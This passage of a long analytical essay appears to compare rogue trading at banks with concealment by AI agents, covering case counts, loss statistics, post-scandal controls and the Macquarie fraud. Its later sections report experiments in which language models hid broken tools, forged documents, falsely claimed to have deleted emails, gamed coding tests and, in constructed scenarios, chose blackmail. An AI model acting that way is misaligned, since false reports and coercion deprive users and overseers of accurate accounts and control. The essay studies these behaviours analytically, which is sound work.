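Euromoney counts Amaranth's trader, Brian Hunter, as a rogue, but the American derivatives regulator accused Amaranth of trying to manipulate gas prices, which is a different offense from hiding positions from an employer. The Jane Street loss shows that the size of a loss reveals little about its cause. Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm had closed much of its risk in the areas where it lost money in July and was being more selective, which is consistent with the firm having known what it held.

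### Cases that depend on the definition

Morat takes his definition from ORX, an association through which banks pool data on their losses. The definition covers deliberate mispricing of positions as well as unauthorized trades, so the JPMorgan case could still qualify because of its favorable marks. But the losses those marks hid were below the threshold.

Morat also quotes a simpler definition from Neil Roth, a risk manager at BNP Paribas. Roth defines a rogue trader as someone who trades a product or an amount without authorization and usually tries to conceal it. Because this definition doesn't require concealment, it would include a broker at MF Global who lost $141 million on wheat futures in a few hours in 2008, too quickly for any long deception.

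The hardest case to classify on Morat's list is Showa Shell, a Japanese oil company that lost about $1.5 billion on currency contracts in 1993. Morat describes how the losses were concealed and asks whether the company was hedging or speculating. Showa Shell is a sixth case of unauthorized loss if its finance staff exceeded their authority and hid this from the directors, but a case of sanctioned delegation if their superiors approved the positions. Kashima Oil, another Japanese refiner, lost a similar amount the following year and is hard to classify for the same reason.

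The total is therefore sensitive to the rules, though not wildly so.

| Change to the rules | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| No change | 5 |
| Count only banks, which removes Sumitomo | 4 |
| Accept Kerviel's claim that his superiors knew | 4 |
| Raise the threshold to $2 billion | 3 |
| Measure losses in 2026 dollars, which adds Allfirst | 6 |
| Count Showa Shell and Kashima Oil | 7 |
| Lower the threshold to $100 million | At least 8 |

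Rusnak's $691 million loss at Allfirst in 2002 would be roughly $1.25 billion in 2026 dollars. Adjusting for inflation matters because a fixed dollar threshold gets easier to cross as prices rise.

A threshold of $100 million adds Rusnak, the currency options desk at National Australia Bank and the oil trader at Petro-Diamond, who disguised his trades as hedges for customers. The resulting count of eight is a minimum, because this range has many more doubtful cases. Roberts, for example, includes the Credit Suisse distressed-debt desk blamed for $750 million of losses and writedowns from October 2015. The bank's chief executive seemed unsure how his traders had built such large positions, which might mean that they hid the positions or only that he had not been paying attention.

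### What five events can establish

Even if everyone agreed on the five cases, luck would affect the number. Statisticians often model rare events with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that they happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected number over a period is λ, the chance of seeing exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

Five observed events give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 11.7 for the mean, λ. If λ were 11.7, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of seeing five events or fewer, and if it were 1.6, there would be the same chance of seeing five or more. Over the 37 years from 1990 to 2026, the interval corresponds to between one case every 23 years and one every three. For the eight cases above $100 million, the interval is about 3.5 to 15.8.

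The assumption of independence looks doubtful. Leeson, Iguchi and Hamanaka all came to light within 16 months. If five cases fell at random over 37 years, the chance that some 16-month stretch would contain three of them is less than 4 percent. This isn't strong evidence, because the 16-month window was chosen to fit the dates. But one scandal could plausibly expose others by making banks check their traders or frightening traders into confessing. If cases cluster, five events provide less information than the interval suggests.

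The interval is also calculated as if the count were complete. It reflects chance variation, but not mistakes in the rules or frauds that nobody found.

### What loss databases add

Banks record far more losses than newspapers report. Regulators call a loss "operational" if it comes from failed people, processes or systems, or from outside events, rather than from an approved investment that did badly. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, covered 10.6 million such losses at 119 banks in its *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009). It found that very few of the losses accounted for most of the money lost.

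| Losses | Number | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 million | €59.6 billion | 100% |
| €20,000 or more | 171,882 | €53.7 billion | 90% |
| Largest 20 | 20 | €17.6 billion | 29.5% |

The 20 largest losses averaged €880 million, more than 150,000 times the average for all losses. One loss the size of Kerviel's would equal 8 percent of the total.

These data show the concentration of losses better than the frequency of rogue trading. The committee classes unauthorized trading as internal fraud, along with ordinary theft by employees. More than half of the annual losses, by value, fell in a different category, which covers business practices and dealings with clients. This was largely due to a few very large losses, and the committee attributed North American banks' high losses in 2002 to accounting fraud at several of their corporate clients. National supervisors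 removed the banks' names, so outsiders cannot match the 20 largest losses to known scandals.

The period is also too short. Most of the banks supplied three to five years of stable data. If billion-dollar cases happen at the observed rate of one every 7.4 years, a four-year period has about a 58 percent chance of containing none, even if the data cover every trading firm in the world.

ORX has collected data for longer, but full access is largely limited to its members. Its news service compiles a monthly column from reported losses, which shows that such a database covers much more than unauthorized trading. In June 2026 *Op risk data* (2026) led with a $400 million loss at HSBC from external fraud. The October edition led with two decades of money laundering at EFG, a Swiss bank, and also reported that criminals had used a cloned voice to deceive part of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.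 Because it would include losses like these, a total would be a poor estimate of the risk from traders.

Academic researchers face the same shortage. *An internal fraud model for operational losses in retail banking* (2020) uses simulated losses that mimic ORX's data. Such a simulation can reproduce the general pattern, but it cannot provide evidence about a type of disaster missing from the original data. The paper also cites Chernobai and colleagues, who found more internal fraud at institutions that were in financial distress or had fast-growing liabilities. A single average rate would therefore underestimate fraud at these institutions and overestimate it at others.

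### How quickly large losses become rarer

The committee also collected banks' own estimates of losses they had not yet suffered. The typical bank expected a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and one above €194 million once in 1,000 years. So by its estimate, a loss 2.2 times as large was ten times as rare. In the formula used earlier for adviser misconduct, where the chance of exceeding a loss x is proportional to 1 ÷ xᵃ, this implies

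a = log 10 ÷ log (194 ÷ 88) ≈ 2.9

If the same pattern continued, the typical bank would lose €4.9 billion about once in 12 million years. With a = 1, it would lose that much about once in 25,000 years. The two estimates give the same frequency for a €194 million loss but differ by a factor of almost 500 for a loss the size of Kerviel's.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the banks, because the typical bank in the exercise was probably much smaller than Société Générale. But even if every loss were ten times larger, the banks' pattern would imply a €4.9 billion loss only once in about 15,000 years. The five cases show that extending a curve fitted to smaller losses is a risky way to estimate how often a disaster will happen, though they occurred at much larger firms and so don't prove that the typical bank was wrong about itself.

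When a is 1 or less, the mathematical average is infinite. The average loss in a sample then tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because one new loss can outweigh all the earlier ones. Real losses are limited by how much the trader can borrow or the firm can pay. Estimating the average loss from AI agents would also require knowing the most that an agent could lose, since years of small losses might be a poor guide to the average.

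### Traders who recover

A count of losses leaves out traders whose unauthorized bets paid off. Kerviel, for example, ended 2007 with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. If he had stopped then and escaped notice, the count would be four instead of five, even though he had already risked losing several billion euros.

Jérôme Kerviel would have had to explain even a profit. According to Société Générale, his trading assistant recorded a €1.5 billion provision on January 10, 2008, that hid his gain from the previous year. Concealment is easier for a trader who loses money and then wins it all back, because once the balance returns to zero there is no gain or loss left to hide. The false entries may remain in the bank's records, but nobody has a reason to look for them.

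The doubling-up model described earlier suggests how many such traders there could be. With room for five doublings, 1 concealer in 32 is ruined and the other 31 recover. If every known case came to light through ruin, five cases would imply 5 × 32 = 160 concealers, of whom 155 escaped. Replacing five with the interval of 1.6 to 11.7 gives a total of about 50 to 370.

Other assumptions give very different answers.

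| How each concealer behaves | Share ruined | Concealers implied by five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles up in 22 separate episodes | 50% | 10 |
| Doubles up in 10 separate episodes | 27% | 18 |
| Doubles up once, with room for five doublings | 3% | 160 |
| Starts $200,000 behind and bets until reaching zero or a $1 billion loss | 0.02% | 25,000 |

The last row starts from Iguchi's first hidden loss. Ni Mathghamhna's *Rogues' Gallery* puts that loss at only $70,000, which would raise the answer to about 71,000. The model gives 10 or 71,000 depending on details nobody can observe, so it cannot be used to estimate the number of hidden frauds. It does show that the number of known frauds puts almost no upper limit on how many are hidden.

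The figure of 160 also depends on where the doubling starts. For five doublings to reach $1 billion, a trader must already have hidden a loss of about $31 million. Leeson and Rusnak both had hidden losses of roughly that size before they were ruined. But a trader who gets that far has probably been betting for some time and may not stop after one recovery, which is a reason to favor the smaller figures. On the other hand, some traders who hide a loss wait for prices to recover without raising their bets, and they are even less likely to be ruined.

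An employer's checks exposed only one of the five cases, Kerviel's. Checks that missed losses of more than $1 billion for years would probably have missed many smaller losses that disappeared within months.

A company can avoid part of this problem with AI agents by counting unauthorized actions instead of losses. An agent that exceeds its spending limit should count as a failure even if it makes money.

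### Quiet settlements and wrong prices

Some frauds are known to the employer but not to the public. A bank that finds a hidden loss of $5 million may dismiss the trader and absorb the cost without announcing it. Keeping a $1 billion loss private is much harder, since a listed company has to explain a loss that large to its shareholders. The count of losses above $1 billion is therefore probably more complete than the count above $100 million. Even firms that disclose a loss may say little about it. When Mitsubishi announced the $320 million loss at Petro-Diamond, it declined to name the trader, and Querolo had to rely on a person familiar with the matter.

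Wrong prices can also disappear before anyone discovers them. Suppose a trader holds bonds that cost $1 billion and are now worth $800 million, but persuades the bank to value them at $950 million. He has hidden a loss of $150 million. If the borrowers later repay in full, the bank gets its $1 billion back and the false valuation does not show in the final profit. If the borrowers had defaulted, the same conduct might have become a scandal. Unlike a trader who doubles up, he does not need to make another bet, so even a careful review of new trades would not find him.

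### Société Générale's search for other frauds

Société Générale's search for other traders using Kerviel's methods is the best available evidence against there being many undiscovered rogue traders. The inspectors were looking for concealment, so they could find cases that had not yet led to a loss.

Inspectors searched all of Société Générale's equity, bond, currency and commodity transactions in Europe, the Americas and Asia for Kerviel's main techniques. They also looked for people with several warning signs, such as letters from an exchange, a portfolio that nobody else used, or a move to the trading desk from a job that had taught them how the controls worked. They identified 315 people to examine, 179 in equities and 136 in the other businesses. The inspectors checked these people's trades, interviewed them, their managers and support staff, and found no other fraud that used similar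 methods.

The result applies only to those methods. The search would probably have caught Adoboli's false trades at UBS, but not Iguchi's secret sales of securities. It would also have missed a trader who put the wrong price on a bond, unless he happened to show the warning signs. The inspectors left out brokerage, fund management and financing because fraud works differently there. They also relied partly on interviews, and Kerviel had shown how convincingly a trader could answer questions. They worked for a bank that had good reason to hope the problem was confined to one man, although concealing a second fraud would have been very dangerous for the bank.

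Even if 160 traders worldwide had concealed their trading at some point during the 37 years, a perfect search of one bank could easily find nothing. If each hid his trading for two and a half years, about as long as Kerviel did, only about 11 would be active at any moment. If they were spread evenly over 50 large trading firms, an assumed but modest number, there would be about 0.2 per firm, and about an 80 percent chance that any one firm had none.

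With 25,000 concealers, each firm would have about 34 at any given time, and a search that caught one in five would almost certainly find at least one. But if each concealer needed only a month to recover their losses, a firm would have about one at any given time, and the same search would again have about an 80 percent chance of finding nothing. The bank's result is therefore good evidence against thousands of long-running frauds like Kerviel's, but weak evidence against a few hundred of them or a much larger number of brief ones.

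## Whether later controls made rogue trading rarer

Since Adoboli in 2011, no known rogue trader has cost an employer more than $1 billion. Banks and regulators tightened their controls after each big scandal, which may be part of the reason. But five such cases in 37 years are too few to show that the controls worked, and smaller frauds have continued.

### What changed after each scandal

| Change | Prompted by | Failure it addressed | What it left open |
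|---|---|---|---|
| Separating trading from settlement | Barings, 1995 | Leeson ran his own back office | A trader could still enter and cancel false trades |
| Reports on cancelled and amended trades | Société Générale, 2008 | Kerviel cancelled false trades before anyone confirmed them | Someone has to read the reports |
| Two weeks' continuous leave | Société Générale, 2008 | Kerviel rarely took time off | A trader may keep working from home |
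| Limits on what each trader can buy and sell | Société Générale, 2008 | False trades made Kerviel's net position look small | A trader could still hide losses with false prices |
| Checks on orders before they reach the market | Growth of automated trading | Software could send orders that nobody had checked | Positions hidden in a bank's own records |
| Limits on banks' trading for their own profit | The 2008 financial crisis | Banks took large risks with their own money | Bets that look like hedges |

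After Société Générale announced its loss, the FSA spoke informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London. In March 2008 it published 17 questions and recommendations, according to Risk.net's *FSA releases systems and controls questions on SG rogue trading incident*. Finextra's *FSA warns on rogue trader risks* reported that it wanted banks to encourage or require traders to take two consecutive weeks off. It also wanted banks to reward front-office managers for good oversight, such as telling senior management about a trader with many cancelled and amended trades. Risk.net's *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls* reported that firms then improved their rules on leave, computer access and cancelled trades, but still had gaps.

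European supervisors followed in October 2010 with CEBS's *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities*, which set out 17 principles. Banks had to limit the value that each trader could buy and sell, according to MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010). If such a limit applies to the sum of purchases and sales, a fictitious trade no longer helps a trader stay under it, because it adds to the total instead of cancelling out a real trade.

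Banks had until the end of June 2011 to comply with the CEBS guidelines on operational risk in market activities, according to Risk.net's *Cebs issues finalised guidelines on op risk in market activities*. UBS discovered Adoboli's fraud less than three months later. Its reports on cancelled trades had failed to reach the right supervisor. The existence of new rules is therefore weak evidence that banks became harder to deceive.

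Checks on orders can stop runaway software like Knight's, but they do little about false entries that never leave the bank. The Volcker Rule, which American regulators adopted in 2013, bars banks from most short-term trading for their own profit, so traders have fewer chances to make a huge unauthorized bet. But the rule still allows hedging and dealing for clients, and Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli all made their bets look hedged.

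### Krawiec's argument against self-regulation

In *The Return of the Rogue* (2009), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that Basel II, one of the most ambitious reforms, would do little to prevent rogue trading. This international standard required banks to hold capital against operational losses. Under the simplest method, a bank held capital equal to 15 percent of its gross income. The largest banks could use their own models if supervisors approved. Krawiec called this "enforced self-regulation" because each firm designs its own rules and polices itself, while the state threatens stricter treatment if it does so badly.

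The threat works only if supervisors can recognize a bad model. They can do this for market risk, because losses should exceed a one-day VaR at the 99 percent level on only two or three of a year's 250 trading days, and ten such days would be a clear sign of a bad model. But suppose a bank estimates that it will suffer a ruinous fraud once in 1,000 years. If it is right, it has a 99 percent chance of avoiding one over the next ten years. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 90 percent, so ten years without a ruinous fraud are almost no evidence that the model is right.

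Krawiec also thought the banks most at risk would be the least likely to admit it. In her view, managers tolerate broken limits because bold, independent traders make money. At National Australia Bank, a board committee discussed Rusnak's losses in May 2002 and decided that the bank's use of VaR and other measures protected it from similar harm. Yet the bank distrusted its own VaR figures and regularly let its currency options desk exceed its limits. Researchers cited by Krawiec calculated that the simplest Basel II method would have steadily lowered the bank's capital requirement from 2001 to 2004, when the unauthorized trading took place.

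Some critics thought regulation was unnecessary because banks gain nothing from operational failures. Krawiec agreed about typing errors and crashed computers, but not about rogue trading, because the same culture can produce both profits and fraud. Other critics expected the market to eliminate badly run banks. She replied that governments had just shown they would not let large banks collapse.

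Krawiec also answered the argument that extra capital makes banks safer even if the models are poor. She wrote that it could create false confidence and encourage banks to work on lowering the estimate instead of the risk. This is her least convincing reply, because capital can help a bank survive a fraud it failed to prevent. Barings had too little to absorb Leeson's loss, while Société Générale and UBS survived larger ones. All her cases come from firms that suffered scandals, so they cannot show whether similar rules might make other banks more careful.

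In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to replace banks' own models of operational risk with a standard formula. This removed much of the self-regulation Krawiec had objected to, but a formula based largely on income cannot be used to identify a rogue trader. She preferred more direct measures, such as making two-week vacations compulsory in the United States and having examiners look for improbable profits. She noted that Iguchi took no days off in 11 years, while Rusnak took his two weeks but traded from home. Compulsory leave therefore works only if the bank also cuts off the trader's access.

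### Macquarie and other recent cases

In February 2022 the Australian bank Macquarie discovered that a junior commodities trader in London had hidden losses with 426 fictitious trades over 20 months. Unwinding his positions cost about $57.8 million. The FCA later banned the trader, Travis Klein, according to CMS's *FCA* (2024).

Klein recorded futures trades that had never taken place. Every evening, staff compared the bank's futures records with the exchange's, but this check excluded trades with future clearing dates. Klein gave his false trades future clearing dates and kept postponing them.

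A weekly report on cancelled, amended and backdated trades should have exposed him. Between June 2020 and December 2021, he made 9,269 of his desk's 13,311 such changes, or 70 percent. But the report left out exchange-cleared futures until May 2021. After that, it included them but automatically marked them as explained, because the bank assumed the evening comparison would catch any problems.

Klein also learned that staff had to investigate backdated trades only if their net effect on profit exceeded $50,000, so he entered offsetting false trades to stay below that threshold. He sent 46 falsified price quotes to the team that was supposed to verify his valuations independently.

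Macquarie already knew about many of the weaknesses. Two outside reviews and an internal audit had criticized its controls before Klein's first fictitious trade, but the bank assigned too few dedicated staff to the project meant to fix them. The FCA concluded that the project would probably have exposed him much earlier if the bank had run it properly. Macquarie settled and was fined £13 million. The regulator treated it as an aggravating factor that two bulletins in 2008 had warned firms about unauthorized trading.

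Staff missed earlier chances to catch Klein. In July 2020 they noticed that several of his trades had gone for days without a matching entry from the exchange, but nobody followed up after an initial discussion. In November 2021 at least one employee knew that he was giving trades future clearing dates, but the fraud continued for another three months. On February 23, 2022, a routine risk report showed a limit breach after Klein closed and then reopened a trade. Staff met him the next day, and he confessed.

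Société Générale had another case in 2023, when it dismissed a trader in Hong Kong over unauthorized positions, reportedly before they had caused a loss. A count of rogue trading cases based on losses would leave this one out.

FMSB's *Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025), a draft statement of good practice from an industry standards board, acknowledges that basic standards "have not advanced consistently across markets or jurisdictions" and warns that unauthorized trading could still occur or go undetected. It does not count a warning as a control if the trader can dismiss it, which would rule out most of the pop-up messages in Citigroup's 2022 error.

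### Testing the trend

Even if the rate of large cases never changed, they might all have fallen in the earlier years by chance. From 1995 to 2011, a period of 17 years, there were five losses above $1 billion. There were none in the 15 years from 2012 to 2026. At a constant rate, the chance that all five would fall in the first period is

(17 ÷ 32)⁵ ≈ 0.042, or about 4 percent

This looks like fairly strong evidence of a decline, but 1995 is a convenient starting point because two of the five cases came to light that year. The full count starts in 1990 and includes five earlier years without a case. The chance then becomes

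(22 ÷ 37)⁵ ≈ 0.074, or about 7 percent

The result also depends on which cases count.

| Cases included | 1990–2011 | 2012–2026 | Chance of a split at least this uneven toward the early years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $1 billion | 5 | 0 | 7% |
| Above $1 billion, banks only | 4 | 0 | 12% |
| Above $2 billion | 3 | 0 | 21% |
| Above $1 billion in 2026 dollars | 6 | 0 | 4% |
| Above $1 billion, with Showa Shell and Kashima Oil | 7 | 0 | 3% |
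| Above $100 million | 7 | 1 | 10% |

Dividing the years at the end of 2011 also makes the decline look larger, because the last case, Adoboli's, falls just inside the earlier period. If the later period begins in 2009, after the FSA's advice, it includes his case. The probability that at most one of the five cases would fall in that period by chance is about 20 percent.

The same test would have given slightly stronger evidence of a decline at the end of 2007 than it does now. There had been three cases from 1990 to 1996 and none in the following 11 years. If the rate had been constant, the chance of all three falling in the first 7 of those 18 years would have been (7 ÷ 18)³, or about 6 percent. The gap ended three weeks into 2008, when Société Générale discovered Kerviel's positions.

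The calculation also treats the cases as independent. If the discoveries of Leeson, Iguchi and Hamanaka were connected, as their timing suggests, counting them as one event would be more reasonable. That leaves three events, and the chance that all three would fall before 2012 is about 21 percent.

Trading itself has changed. After Adoboli's fraud, UBS said it would halve the risk-weighted assets in its investment bank over five years. If opportunities for billion-dollar bets had halved everywhere after 2011, the later 15 years would be equivalent to only 7.5 earlier ones, and the chance of all five cases falling in the earlier 22 years would rise to (22 ÷ 29.5)⁵, or 23 percent. Inflation works in the other direction, because it makes a billion-dollar loss easier to reach in later years.

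Some cases may also be undiscovered. Iguchi and Hamanaka each hid losses for about a decade, so a trader who began hiding losses in 2018 could still be doing so. If one more billion-dollar case had come to light between 2012 and 2026, the chance of so few cases in that period would have been about 22 percent.

This evidence doesn't show that the controls failed, but the record is too short to tell whether they halved the rate of rogue trading or nearly eliminated it. If they had halved the earlier rate, there would still be about an 18 percent chance of no cases in 15 years.

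### Fewer attempts, earlier detection or smaller losses

Suppose 100 traders start hiding losses in a decade and 2 percent of them, or two traders, go on to lose $1 billion each. A bank regulator could cut the number of billion-dollar losses to one by deterring half of the 100 traders, by catching one of those two early, or by keeping one of those two from building such a large position. The number of billion-dollar losses alone wouldn't show which of these had happened.

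There is little evidence about how often people attempt rogue trading. Krawiec cites research suggesting that banks may never disclose some losses, even ones as large as $100 million. Macquarie's loss was slightly more than half that, and the public knows the details because the regulator published them. A short list of recent cases could mean that fewer traders are hiding losses or that banks are disclosing fewer of the losses they find.

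Detection appears to have improved, but the known cases are biased towards short frauds in recent years. Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli hid their trading for between 30 and 35 months, compared with 20 months for Klein and seven for the trader at Petro-Diamond. A fraud that began in 2020 and lasts ten years would not have been discovered yet.

Klein lost about one-fortieth as much as Adoboli, although his deception lasted more than half as long. Earlier detection alone is unlikely to explain the gap in losses, and smaller positions probably mattered more. Even so, Macquarie substantially reduced its risk limits for the assets Klein had traded.

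Banks can measure detection without waiting for another fraud. The Full FX's *FMSB Issues Good Practice Statement on Unauthorised Trading* reports that the FMSB recommends regular tests of controls. A bank could, for example, have someone enter 20 harmless fictitious trades and record how many the staff found and how quickly. A company could similarly test its monitoring of AI agents by planting unauthorized actions in a safe copy of its systems. The tests would need to include attempts to exploit known thresholds and exclusions, because a monitor that catches careless mistakes might still miss someone like Klein.

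## Why agents conceal: traders' motives and experiments on AI models

Several of the best-known rogue traders, including Iguchi and Hamanaka, began by hiding a small loss they hoped to win back. Roberts traces the pattern to 1974, when Marc Colombo, a currency dealer at the Lugano branch of Lloyds Bank International, lost £33 million trying to recoup earlier losses. Leeson has said he first used account 88888 to hide a junior colleague's mistake, so the first loss may not have been his own.

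A trader who will lose his job over any loss has little reason not to gamble, but psychologists have found other reasons to carry on. Kahneman and Tversky found that most people would rather gamble than accept a certain loss, even if the gamble loses more on average. In the 1970s Barry Staw asked people to play executives who invest in one of a company's two divisions and later decide how to divide more money between them. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) recounts that people gave the most money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. Staw called this escalation of commitment. A bank that promised not to fire traders who reported a loss would remove the career motive, but traders might still dislike making the loss final or admitting that they had been wrong.

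### Kerviel's hidden profit

Roberts thinks Kerviel also doubled his bets to recover hidden losses, but this doesn't fit Société Générale's records, which show a large hidden profit at the end of 2007. The bank's inspectors found no sign that he had embezzled money, although they could not examine accounts he might have held at other banks.

They did find that some of his hidden profits had ended up in his official results, which raised the bonus he could expect. According to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth* (2008), he received a bonus of €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got half of that.

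The bonus explains only part of what he did. About €22 million of his official profit could not have come from his authorized trading, but a €30 billion position earns that much when the market moves 0.07 percent in its favor. If he had wanted only to improve his official results, he could have taken far smaller positions. He also had to hide most of his gains, so a trader can have a reason to conceal his trading without having lost money.

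The bonus explanation fits Joseph Jett better. He ran government bond trading at the Wall Street bank Kidder Peabody, which fired him in 1994. According to Roberts, he invented $350 million of trades to increase his $9 million bonus and cover up losses.

Accounts of traders' personalities are less useful. finews.asia's *What Makes a Rogue Trader?* describes rogue traders as competitive, calm under pressure and motivated by money and the respect of the trading floor. In the BBC's *The psychology of the rogue trader*, a man who trains bank recruits defines any trader as someone focused on short-term profit. Many honest traders must fit both descriptions, so neither would help a bank find the dishonest ones.

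### Control balance theory

The sociologist Charles Tittle proposed that people are more likely to break rules when the control they exercise is out of balance with the control others exercise over them, a relation he called the control ratio. People with too little control may break rules to escape others' control, and people with too much may do so because they expect nobody to stop them. In his theory, an imbalance leads to misconduct when something provokes the person, they have an opportunity, and neither outside constraints nor self-control is strong enough to prevent it.

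In *Essays on rogue traders and collusive rogue trading*, Rafeld (2018) applied the theory to Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli, using official investigations, academic research and press reports. The theory plausibly fits Kerviel. He was a junior trader whose bonus, according to press commentators, was smaller than his colleagues', which could have provoked him. He also had no direct manager for two and a half months in early 2007, just as he began to build his very large positions.

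But the same facts could support either kind of imbalance. Kerviel's rank suggests he had too little control, while his supervision suggests he had too much. We also can't tell from three known offenders how well the theory predicts misconduct. To test it, researchers would have to measure the control ratios of many traders, including honest ones, before anyone knew which of them would break the rules.

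Gérard puts less weight on the individual. He finds an attitude that rules allow exceptions in the trader, the bank and the state. This explanation fits the fact that Kerviel's first manager tolerated his unauthorized bets within the day, but it does not explain why other traders at the same bank stayed within their limits.

### Failed work reported as success

Experiments on AI agents have found a lot of concealment without any obvious motive. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 200 tasks that the models could not properly complete. In some tasks the file-reading tool was broken, and in others the requested document did not exist. The instructions contained no threats, rewards or encouragement to lie.

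When the file reader was broken, the models answered without mentioning the problem in an average of 62.5 percent of cases. The rate ranged from 27.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi K2, a Chinese model. When the document did not exist, the models created a fake and passed it off as genuine 45 percent of the time. One agent searched for a drug dose, recorded that it had found none, and gave a specific dose anyway.

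Some of these failures, though not the forged documents, have a fairly innocent explanation. Many of the instructions required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left no obvious place to report a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 88–95 percent to 48–73 percent. Telling the models not to guess and to report problems also reduced concealment but did not eliminate it.

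Newer models have done better in some tests. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 tasks in simulated versions of everyday applications such as email and shopping. Each task included a source of pressure, such as a corrupted file, a limit on searches or a notice from someone in authority, but the agent could always give an honest report. Another AI model compared the reports with records of what the agents had seen and done. It found misleading reports in none of the 472 runs it could judge for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and in 25 percent of the runs it could judge for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run, Gemini reached its search limit before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted every email the user wanted removed.

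OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra misled the user in 7 of the 405 runs with a clear verdict from the judge, or 1.7 percent. Another 72 runs had no clear verdict. If the model misled the user in all of those too, the rate would be 79 out of 477, or about 17 percent.

These results are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because the earlier models faced only impossible tasks. A second 2026 test is much less reassuring. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that added an inducement to deceive. Two models appear in both tests.

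| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, under pressure | 0% | 15% |
| Xu and colleagues, tool use: neutral, then induced | 9%, 36% | 2%, 37% |
| Xu and colleagues, coding: neutral, then induced | 20%, 64% | 2%, 32% |
| Xu and colleagues, long tasks: neutral, then induced | 58%, 83% | 2%, 48% |

Claude Opus 5 looks more honest than GPT-5.6 Sol in the first test and less honest in most of the second. The tests used different tasks and AI judges. Zhang and colleagues also counted only misleading reports, while Xu and colleagues counted misleading actions too, such as exploiting a weakness in a coding test. The judge in the second test agreed with human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled cases, so careless judging is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A company can't assume that a rate from either test applies to its own work.

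### Threats and rewards

Xu and colleagues based their inducements on theories of human fraud. They used four kinds: pressure (a penalty for failure), incentive (a reward for success), opportunity (weak checks) and conflict (competing demands). On the tool tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, while pressure produced the least in seven.

The models only read about these rewards and penalties, and nobody showed that they wanted or feared them, so the results don't establish that AI agents care more about a bonus than about losing their jobs. The threats and rewards may also have differed in strength. A promise of a high ranking might work simply by indicating what kind of report the reader wants.

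Claude Opus 5 deceived less often when Xu and colleagues combined the inducements, whereas most people would expect a human to deceive more often. The model deceived in 58.7 percent of cases with an incentive alone and in 19.3 percent when pressure, conflict and opportunity were added. Refusals rose from 24.2 to 57 percent, and many of the model's responses contained safety warnings. The researchers suggest that the combination made the attempted manipulation easier to recognize. They tested only one model and always added the inducements in the same order, so the result may not hold generally.

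Barkett and colleagues tested the fear of dismissal more directly by repeating Staw's experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. They had the model choose a division to receive $10 million, told it that its continued employment depended on sound judgment, and later asked it to divide another $20 million. If the division had done badly, the model gave it $4.65 million on average when it had made the original choice itself, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when a fictional predecessor had. People in Staw's experiment gave more to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

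The model behaved very differently when Barkett and colleagues asked it to play an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years. His stock options, job and reputation were at risk, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college tuition. In this role, the model gave the division an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget. If the model was only predicting what such a man would do, the result is not evidence that it would defend its own failed projects. The experiment also had no version without the personal details, so it cannot show which of them mattered, or whether shame had any effect on its own.

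Barkett and colleagues also reported that pairs of models escalated in 99 percent of trials when they decided as equals, but in 46 percent when one only advised the other. These figures need checking because the paper gives the average share for one division as 46 percent in one group, 99 percent in the other and 49 percent overall, which is impossible for two groups of almost equal size.

Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment" are the closest parallel to a trader protecting himself from dismissal. Researchers gave models considerable autonomy and put obstacles in the way of their goals. According to Anthropic's summary, which appears in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer tested were willing to do some harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate reasoning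 rather than confusion. The researchers constructed the scenarios, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. The experiments show that models could behave this way, but any estimate of how often they would do so in real use would depend heavily on how often real agents meet similar situations.

### Chasing losses

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six older or smaller models play a simulated slot machine, starting each game with $100. Each bet had a 30 percent chance of paying back three times the stake, so it lost 10 percent of the stake on average. A player who wanted to maximize expected winnings would stop at once.

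When every bet was $10, each model went bankrupt in 0 to 3 percent of its games. When the models could choose any stake from $5 to $100, each went bankrupt in 5 to 72 percent. This was partly because larger bets can use up a player's money sooner, so the researchers also compared fixed and chosen bets with the same maximum. Three of the models still went bankrupt more often on average when they could choose.

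An experiment with Meta's small Llama 3.1 model suggests why. The model went bankrupt in 2 percent of games with a fixed $70 stake, 5 percent when it chose one stake at the start and had to keep it, and 85 percent when it could choose a new stake each round. The gap probably exaggerates the effect, because a player who loses the first $70 has only $30 left and cannot place the same bet again. But being able to change the stake after a loss still seems to matter more than being able to choose it once.

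After a loss, the models usually raised their bets less aggressively than the trader in the earlier examples. The bet rose by 58 percent on average as a share of the remaining money. At that rate, a player who had $100 and lost a $20 bet would raise the share from 20 to about 32 percent and bet $25 of the remaining $80. Doubling the stake would mean betting $40. The average somewhat overstates the typical response because the researchers counted any reduction as no change.

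The game did not require concealment, and nobody threatened to dismiss the model. The experiment therefore reproduces one part of Leeson's behavior without the motive that made it rational for him. It also suggests letting an agent place a bet or make a purchase of a set size, but not raise the size after a failure. The experiment did not test newer and larger models, which might not need this precaution.

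### How training could produce concealment

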